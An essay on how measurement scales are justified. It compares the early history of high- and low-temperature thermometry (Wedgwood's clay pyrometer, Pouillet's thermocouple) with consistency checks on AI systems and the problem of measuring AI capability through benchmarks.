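People who can't tell whether an answer is right can still notice when two answers contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet the engine's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move it had recommended.

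In such a case, at least one of the two ratings must be badly wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so stronger play did bring more consistency. Deliberately looking for contradictions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did, so the count also depends on how hard people look.

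The method also works where no game or vote can settle the matter. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects and found 78 cases in which the model refused bail but would have granted bail to the same person with a worse criminal record.

Passing such checks proves much less than failing them, because a forecaster who answers 50% to every question will always give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting errors, using questions whose outcomes had since become known. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted the size of the errors perfectly.

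| Rule the forecasts should obey | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some rules are therefore much more informative than others. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted one forecaster's answers to make them agree with each other. The adjusted forecaster was more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. If developers trained models to pass the checks, the checks could become a much weaker sign of accuracy.

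Forecasts, at least, can eventually be checked against what happened. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks based on questions about events up to 2028. After that, anyone can see whether the most consistent forecasters were also the most accurate.

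## What justifies a first scale: agreement, theory or a common cause

Mercury thermometers don't work in a pottery kiln, because mercury boils at 675°F and a kiln gets far hotter. In the 1770s the English potter Josiah Wedgwood could only describe his fires as red, bright red or white, or by where a pot had stood in one of his own kilns. He complained in *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1782) that these descriptions meant nothing to other people, and that the top of a kiln in one firing was often no hotter than the middle in another. Several people invented instruments for these temperatures, but they had no better instrument to check them against, and their results at first differed by thousands of degrees. Measuring the heat of a kiln is therefore a good test case for the reasons to trust a first scale.

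### Wedgwood's clay

Clay shrinks permanently when heated beyond red heat. Wedgwood made small clay pieces half an inch wide, fired them, let them cool, and slid each one into a channel that narrowed evenly from 0.5 to 0.3 inch. The more a piece had shrunk, the further it slid. He marked 240 degrees along the channel, starting from a red heat visible in daylight. Brass melted at 21 of his degrees, silver at 28 and cast iron at 130.

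Chaldecott's *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)* describes how Wedgwood dropped clay pieces into a red-hot crucible one by one over forty minutes and took them all out three minutes after the last. He concluded that three minutes were enough for a piece to shrink fully. Long and short pieces also shrank in the same proportion, so the clay had passed a small version of Regnault's comparability test.

To convert his degrees to Fahrenheit, Wedgwood used a block of silver, which expands when heated. He measured the expansion in a second channel with its own divisions. Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), gives the steps:

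1. Between spring water at 50°F and boiling water at 212°F, the silver expanded by 8 divisions, so one division stood for 20.25°F.
2. Between 50°F and the boiling point of mercury, which people then put at 600°F, it expanded by 27.5 divisions, or 20°F each.
3. In an oven, the silver stood at 66 divisions when the clay read 2.25 degrees, and at 92 when the clay read 6.25. At 20°F per division, these heats were 1,370°F and 1,890°F.
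4. Four degrees of clay therefore covered 520°F, or 130°F each.

On this conversion, silver melts at 4,717°F and cast iron at 17,977°F. The modern values are 1,763°F and about 2,150°F.

The figures of 20.25 and 20 agreed even better than Wedgwood had expected. Several further trials gave such similar results that he had "little apprehension of any material error". But the close match came from a mistake in the accepted boiling point of mercury. Mercury boils at 675°F, and with that value the figure of 20 would have been 22.7. The silver block should also have been molten at 1,890°F, yet Wedgwood was still pushing it along its channel. He couldn't notice the contradiction because nobody had an independent value for silver's melting point.

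The largest error in Wedgwood's scale came from assuming that clay shrinks evenly as the temperature rises. By modern values, one of his degrees covers roughly 30°F between red heat and melting silver, but only about 4°F between melting silver and melting cast iron. Clay also keeps shrinking if it stays hot, and his calibration pieces spent hours in the oven. Chaldecott points out that nobody could have proved either fault at the time, because nobody could measure such temperatures another way or hold a furnace steady for long enough.

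Other people had trouble reproducing Wedgwood's clay pieces. With a later supply of clay, silver melted at 22 degrees instead of 28, a difference of 780°F by Wedgwood's conversion. French experimenters followed a published analysis that listed the clay as 64% silica, although the analyst had found 47%, and their pieces worked badly.

### Critics who agreed with each other

Later experimenters used other effects of heat. Chaldecott lists their melting points, in degrees Fahrenheit:

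| Experimenter | Method | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood, 1782 | Shrinkage of clay, original conversion | 4,717 | 5,237 |
| Guyton, 1810 | Shrinkage of clay, new conversion | 1,893 | 2,518 |
| Daniell, 1821 | Expansion of platinum | 2,233 | 2,590 |
| Prinsep, 1827 | Alloys, with an air thermometer | 1,830 | – |
| Daniell, 1830 | Expansion of platinum, improved | 1,873 | 2,016 |
| Pouillet, 1836 | Thermocouple, set by an air thermometer | 1,832 | 2,192 |
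| Violle, 1879 | Heat given up by hot metal | 1,749 | 1,895 |
| Modern value | | 1,763 | 1,948 |

None of these methods had a secure basis. Daniell had to assume that platinum expands evenly. People who measured the heat a metal gave up to ice or water had to assume that its heat capacity stays constant. The air thermometer was the best supported, but Regnault's tests came later and stopped far below the melting point of silver. The NYU notes quote Chang's view that each rival standard was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

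This is fair for small differences, but a crude method can still rule out a very large error. If someone heats a piece of metal until silver melts beside it, then drops the metal into ice, it should melt 2.7 times as much ice if silver melts at 4,717°F as it would if silver melts at 1,763°F. For Wedgwood's higher figure to be right, the metal's average heat capacity would have to be only about a third of what people supposed. Platinum's expansion per degree would also have to fall by a similar factor, for no known reason.

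Wedgwood did try this method. He built an ice calorimeter after reading a summary of a paper by Lavoisier and Laplace, but the summary left out their warning that the ice must not be colder than its melting point. His ice was too cold, so some of the water froze again before he could collect it, and he gave up.

Prinsep's and Pouillet's results for silver are the closest pair in the table, differing by only 2 degrees, but both relied on an air thermometer and both were almost 70 degrees too high. Daniell's figure from 1830 is about 40 degrees from theirs, but it adds more support because it came from the expansion of a solid.

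### Where mercury freezes

Mercury thermometers also fail in extreme cold. Johann Gmelin, who travelled in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120°F and trusted it because he believed a thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be deceived. But the mercury had frozen. Mercury shrinks by about 3.5% when it solidifies, as much as liquid mercury would if cooled by about 350°F. Blagden, in *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783), reports that people first thought it froze at five or six hundred degrees below zero.

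Thomas Hutchins measured the freezing point of mercury at Hudson's Bay in the winter of 1781–82. Cavendish describes the apparatus in *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for determining the Degree of Cold*. A small mercury thermometer stood inside a glass vessel, which Hutchins filled with more mercury. The mercury in the vessel froze before the mercury in the thermometer, so the thermometer could still give a reading while the mercury around it was freezing. It read about −40°F (−40°C).

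This removed the error of several hundred degrees, but it still relied on mercury to measure mercury's own freezing point. If mercury contracts unevenly as it nears that point, the reading is wrong. De Luc had argued that mercury contracts evenly all the way down and that alcohol does not, but he had no independent scale to prove it.

In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a *thermocouple*, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated or cooled. He had first checked it against an air thermometer in a very cold paste. The thermocouple gave −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that.

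Pouillet now had a gas, a liquid and an electric current in agreement, which is unlikely to be an accident. But the modern value for mercury's freezing point is −38.8°C, so all of his readings were at least 1.2 degrees too low, an error larger than the differences between them. Their agreement was very good evidence against −120°F, but poor evidence of the value to within a degree.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

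Chang's account of such cases is a form of *coherentism*, the view that beliefs can justify one another without resting on any belief that needs no support. Its rival, *foundationalism*, requires a belief of that kind, which neither Wedgwood nor Pouillet had. The obvious objection to coherentism is that a set of beliefs can be consistent and false. According to the NYU notes, Chang answers that coherence should guide progress rather than serve as final proof. He borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared us to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. Wedgwood had only one method, while his critics had several that were at least consistent with one another.

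Chang sets two conditions for extending a scale beyond its original range. The new standard should fit what people already know about the new range, for example that white-hot iron is hotter than red-hot iron. It should also agree with the old standard wherever both work. These conditions make sense only if people already believe that temperature continues beyond the range of their thermometers. Wedgwood evidently believed this, since he worked hard to connect his degrees to Fahrenheit's. Under Bridgman's strict operationalism, however, he had only defined a new quantity.

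Chang also thinks a flawed standard can help reveal its own flaws, just as he can see the scratches on his glasses while wearing them. In one of his examples, Fahrenheit mixed hot and cold liquids and found that the temperature of the vessel affected the result. The vessel should start at the final temperature of the mixture, which is what the experiment is meant to find.

Suppose that the liquids alone would settle at 25 degrees, and that the vessel takes up a tenth as much heat per degree as they do. If the vessel starts at 50, the mixture settles at

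(10 × 25 + 1 × 50) / 11 = 27.3

The experimenter repeats the test with the vessel at 27.3 and gets 25.2. A third round gives 25.02. Each round removes ten elevenths of the remaining error.

This works even with a badly spaced thermometer, because the experimenter only needs the vessel and the mixture to give the same reading. For the same reason, the method doesn't correct the spacing. If the thermometer reads 22 in water at 25 degrees, the series will settle on 22. Iteration corrects only errors that affect the result of the next round.

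Chang accepts that scientists have to judge progress by qualities such as precision and consistency, because nobody can inspect the true temperature to see how close a measurement is to it. This describes well what the makers of thermometers did, but it explains less well why agreement deserves trust. Two astrologers who learned from the same handbook will also agree, so something besides consistency must separate Pouillet's instruments from them.

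### One cause behind many effects

On a common-cause account, agreement between instruments matters as evidence about the world. Ice melts, alcohol expands and skin feels warm in roughly the same circumstances, which suggests that a single property causes all these effects. If several very different instruments agree, the simplest explanation is often that they respond to that property. Chang could accept much of this, since he never says that every kind of agreement is equally valuable.

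The account also gives a reason to prefer one spacing of degrees. If temperature has simple relations with many effects, any quantity that rises with it, such as its cube, is related to the same effects in more complicated ways. The property worth naming is the one that has the simplest relations with the most effects. Thomson's absolute temperature is a good candidate because it appears in the laws of both engines and gases.

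But the conclusion depends on how likely a common cause was beforehand. People had felt heat flow from hot things to cold ones long before they built thermometers, so a single property was plausible from the start. Someone who finds that a town's crime rate, rents and noise levels rise together has much less reason to look for one hidden quantity called "urbanness". Simplicity is also a matter of judgement, and Dalton thought his own scale made the laws simpler.

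### Isaac's fixed points

Isaac defends a narrower realism, which does not require the theory behind a measurement to be true. On this view, successful measurement reveals *fixed points*, stable features of the world at definite distances from one another. For example, oxygen will still freeze at the same place on the scale even if physicists change their minds about what heat is.

Isaac's main example is *Avogadro's number*, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance called a mole. Jean Perrin calculated it from the way tiny grains jitter in a liquid as molecules strike them. Robert Millikan measured the electric charge of a single electron using drops of oil. The charge of a whole mole of electrons was already known, so he could divide one by the other. With modern values,

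96,485 / (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹) = 6.02 × 10²³

Perrin used the jitter as his evidence, while Millikan treated it as a nuisance because it disturbed his drops. Other physicists got similar numbers from the glow of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky. All of them assumed that matter consists of particles, so Isaac doesn't count their agreement as support for that assumption, but none of them assumed the number itself.

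Isaac adds that agreement between numbers is harder to produce by convention than agreement about categories. Astronomers can settle whether Pluto is a planet by changing the definition, but if two thermometers read 100 and 103 in the same steam, no definition removes the difference, because the distance between those numbers is fixed before any measurement. Early measurements of Avogadro's number often agreed only on the order of magnitude. By 2014 physicists knew it to at least nine significant figures, which would be impossible if nature had no stable value to measure.

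This is a strong argument that something is fixed, but a weaker one about the distances between the fixed points. On the Celsius scale, mercury freezes 38.8 degrees below the melting point of ice and water boils 100 degrees above it, so the upper interval is 2.6 times the lower one. On Thomson's scale of 1848, it is only 2.0 times the lower one. Both scales have the same fixed points in the same order, and experimenters could measure them equally precisely on either. The argument is enough for Isaac to be a realist about the points, but realism about the distances also requires a reason to choose between the scales.

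Precision alone is not enough to justify a scale either. Wedgwood repeated his measurement in boiling water many times, and the silver always stopped at exactly 8 divisions, but this consistency did not show that his scale was correct. Isaac therefore also requires agreement between methods that rest on different theories.

### Whether there is one thing to measure

The realist accounts assume that the quantity being measured exists, which is open to doubt for AI capability. Suppose model A scores 90% on coding and 60% on translation, while model B scores 70% and 85%. If the two skills count equally, B is ahead by 77.5 to 75. If coding counts for 70% of the total, A is ahead by 81 to 74.5. More precise testing wouldn't settle which model is more capable, because the answer depends on what the models are for.

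A deflationist concludes that people should mostly stop asking how capable AI is in general and ask narrower questions. Someone worried about computer crime could count successful attacks and follow the price of insurance, and someone worried about jobs could look at employment. Each measure has faults, but people understand what it would mean for unemployment to double, which is unclear for capability.

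Some general comparisons are still meaningful under deflation. Doctors have no unit of health, yet they can say that an athlete is healthier than a patient in intensive care, and that this gap is larger than the one between the athlete and a typical office worker. Similarly, one can say that the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2020. The deflationist rejects precise claims about rates, such as the claim that general progress has doubled in speed.

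The deflationist may still be giving up too early. In 1700 a sceptic could have pointed out that thermometers disagreed and that nobody knew what heat was. But thermometer makers could at least compare instruments in the same melting ice. Perrier notes that AI systems change as developers update them, and that their performance can vary greatly with context. Two laboratories testing identical copies of a model may get different results if they phrase the questions differently.

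Perrier therefore wants evaluators to check whether the relation "at least as capable as" has the properties a scale needs. One is *transitivity*, which means that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. If transitivity fails, no single number can represent the relation. This gives realists and deflationists something to test, although the result still depends on how people decide which of two models is more capable.

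### Theory before the benchmark

Other writers want a theory of the capability before anyone builds the test. Kalaitzidis proposes that evaluators state the capability, work out what a system would need to have it, and then ask whether a system without those features could pass. For example, a benchmark might test whether a system learns from its surroundings as it acts by counting the attempts it needs before it succeeds. But a system that was trained on similar tasks beforehand, and no longer changes, might also succeed quickly, so the benchmark can't distinguish learning on the spot from earlier training.

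Evaluators who skip this step are still using a theory, as *Position* shows with an experiment. It analyses the answers of seven language models on eight tasks under four theories of capability. One theory connects film recommendation only to social reasoning, so it attributes poor results on that task to weak social reasoning. Another theory also connects the task to world knowledge, and under it the same answers give the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

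*Position* recommends repeating an evaluation under several plausible theories and reporting where the conclusions change. In this experiment, the models' overall rankings mostly stayed the same under two of the theories, average accuracy and item response theory. This agreement is stronger evidence for the models' ranking than for any claim about what a particular model lacks.

The history of temperature suggests that we shouldn't demand a correct theory from the start. In 1780 the leading theory was that heat is a fluid, and Thomson's definition of temperature came only after people had worked with thermometers for decades without a good theory. A wrong theory can still help if it makes definite claims that an experiment can contradict. Kalaitzidis accepts this standard and says we should reject the proposed method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new situations just as well.

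### How agreement misleads

All these accounts give some weight to agreement between measures, but agreement can mislead. The measures may share an error, or they may respond to different things that usually change together.

A shared error is invisible in any comparison between the instruments that share it. Suppose each instrument's reading is

reading = T + s + e

where T is the true value, s is an error common to all the instruments, and e is an error peculiar to one. Subtracting one reading from another removes both T and s. The difference can therefore be tiny while s is large, and adding more instruments with the same s doesn't help. Prinsep's and Pouillet's figures for silver may be an example.

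People can also create agreement by selecting for it. The world's official time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks. According to Isaac, clocks that stayed close to earlier averages get more weight. If most of them drifted together, the average would drift with them. Timekeepers guard against this by comparing the average with caesium clocks, which count a natural oscillation. A test maker who keeps only the questions that correlate with the rest also produces agreement, but often has no comparable check.

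Measures of different things can agree as well as measures of the same thing. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary rise together, and someone who tested only children might take both as signs of one quantity called growth. Among adults of the same age, the connection largely disappears. Similarly, the shrinkage of Wedgwood's clay depends on firing time as well as temperature, so it tracks temperature well only when all firings last about the same time. A potter may even find the combined effect of time and temperature more useful to know than temperature alone.

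Suppose someone finds that two instruments agree and considers four explanations. The invented figures below compare a pair of similar instruments, tested under ordinary conditions, with a pair that work differently from each other, tested over a wide range.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | After similar instruments agree | After different instruments agree over a wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
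| Same property, no serious shared error | 50% | 55% | 83% |
| Shared error | 20% | 22% | 7% |
| Different properties that usually move together | 20% | 22% | 7% |
| No connection | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that similar instruments would agree 90% of the time under any of the first three explanations, so their agreement rules out little except a lack of any connection. For different instruments tested over a wide range, it assumes that a shared error or a loose connection would produce agreement only 20% of the time, so agreement is much stronger evidence against both. Chang, Isaac and the common-cause realist disagree about what this evidence ultimately supports, but all have reason to prefer the second kind of test.

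### Tests that agreement could fail

Instruments that work in different ways are less likely to share an error. Isaac gives an example from colour vision. In the late nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz used the way people matched lights to work out how sensitive the eye's receptors are to each colour. Twentieth-century physiologists measured how fast nerves fired in tissue from the eyes of animals such as cows. The results agree closely, and a person's choice of words or numbers couldn't have affected the animals' nerves. Psychologists who want to support a scale of sensation rarely have such a good second method.

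AI indexes fall short of this standard when they use many of the same benchmarks, or different benchmarks that all favour answers a computer can check. A test-based index and a record of how much useful work a system does for a company would be more independent of each other. If they disagreed, at least one would be a poor guide to general capability. Agreement between them would be less likely to result from a flaw in the tests.

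A wide range matters because two different curves can look alike over a narrow one. The square of a number rises almost in a straight line between 1.0 and 1.1, but it clearly curves between 1 and 10. Wedgwood matched his clay to the silver over 4 degrees and then used the result up to 160, the greatest heat he had reached. For AI, including both weak and strong models is not enough, because almost every skill has improved since 2020 and so measures of unrelated skills will correlate across the whole period. A better test would compare models released in the same month by different developers, or models deliberately trained to be good at one skill and bad at another.

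Predictions help because nobody can adjust them afterwards. An experimenter who knows the accepted answer may keep looking for mistakes until the result comes close to it, and then stop. Daniell's second figure for the melting point of silver was 360 degrees lower than his first and much closer to Prinsep's, which was published between the two. Nothing suggests that Daniell worked this way, and his apparatus had improved, but his result would be stronger evidence if he had not known Prinsep's.

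AI evaluators could avoid the problem with little effort. Before they run a new set of tasks, they could publish the score that each index predicts for every model, with a margin of error. The tasks would have to be new, because developers can train on old ones, and should be chosen by someone who doesn't maintain any of the indexes. Accurate predictions would show that an index can predict results beyond the benchmarks used to build it. To test the index's spacing as well, evaluators would have to include predictions that stretching part of the scale would change, such as how much extra computation a model needs to gain another ten points.
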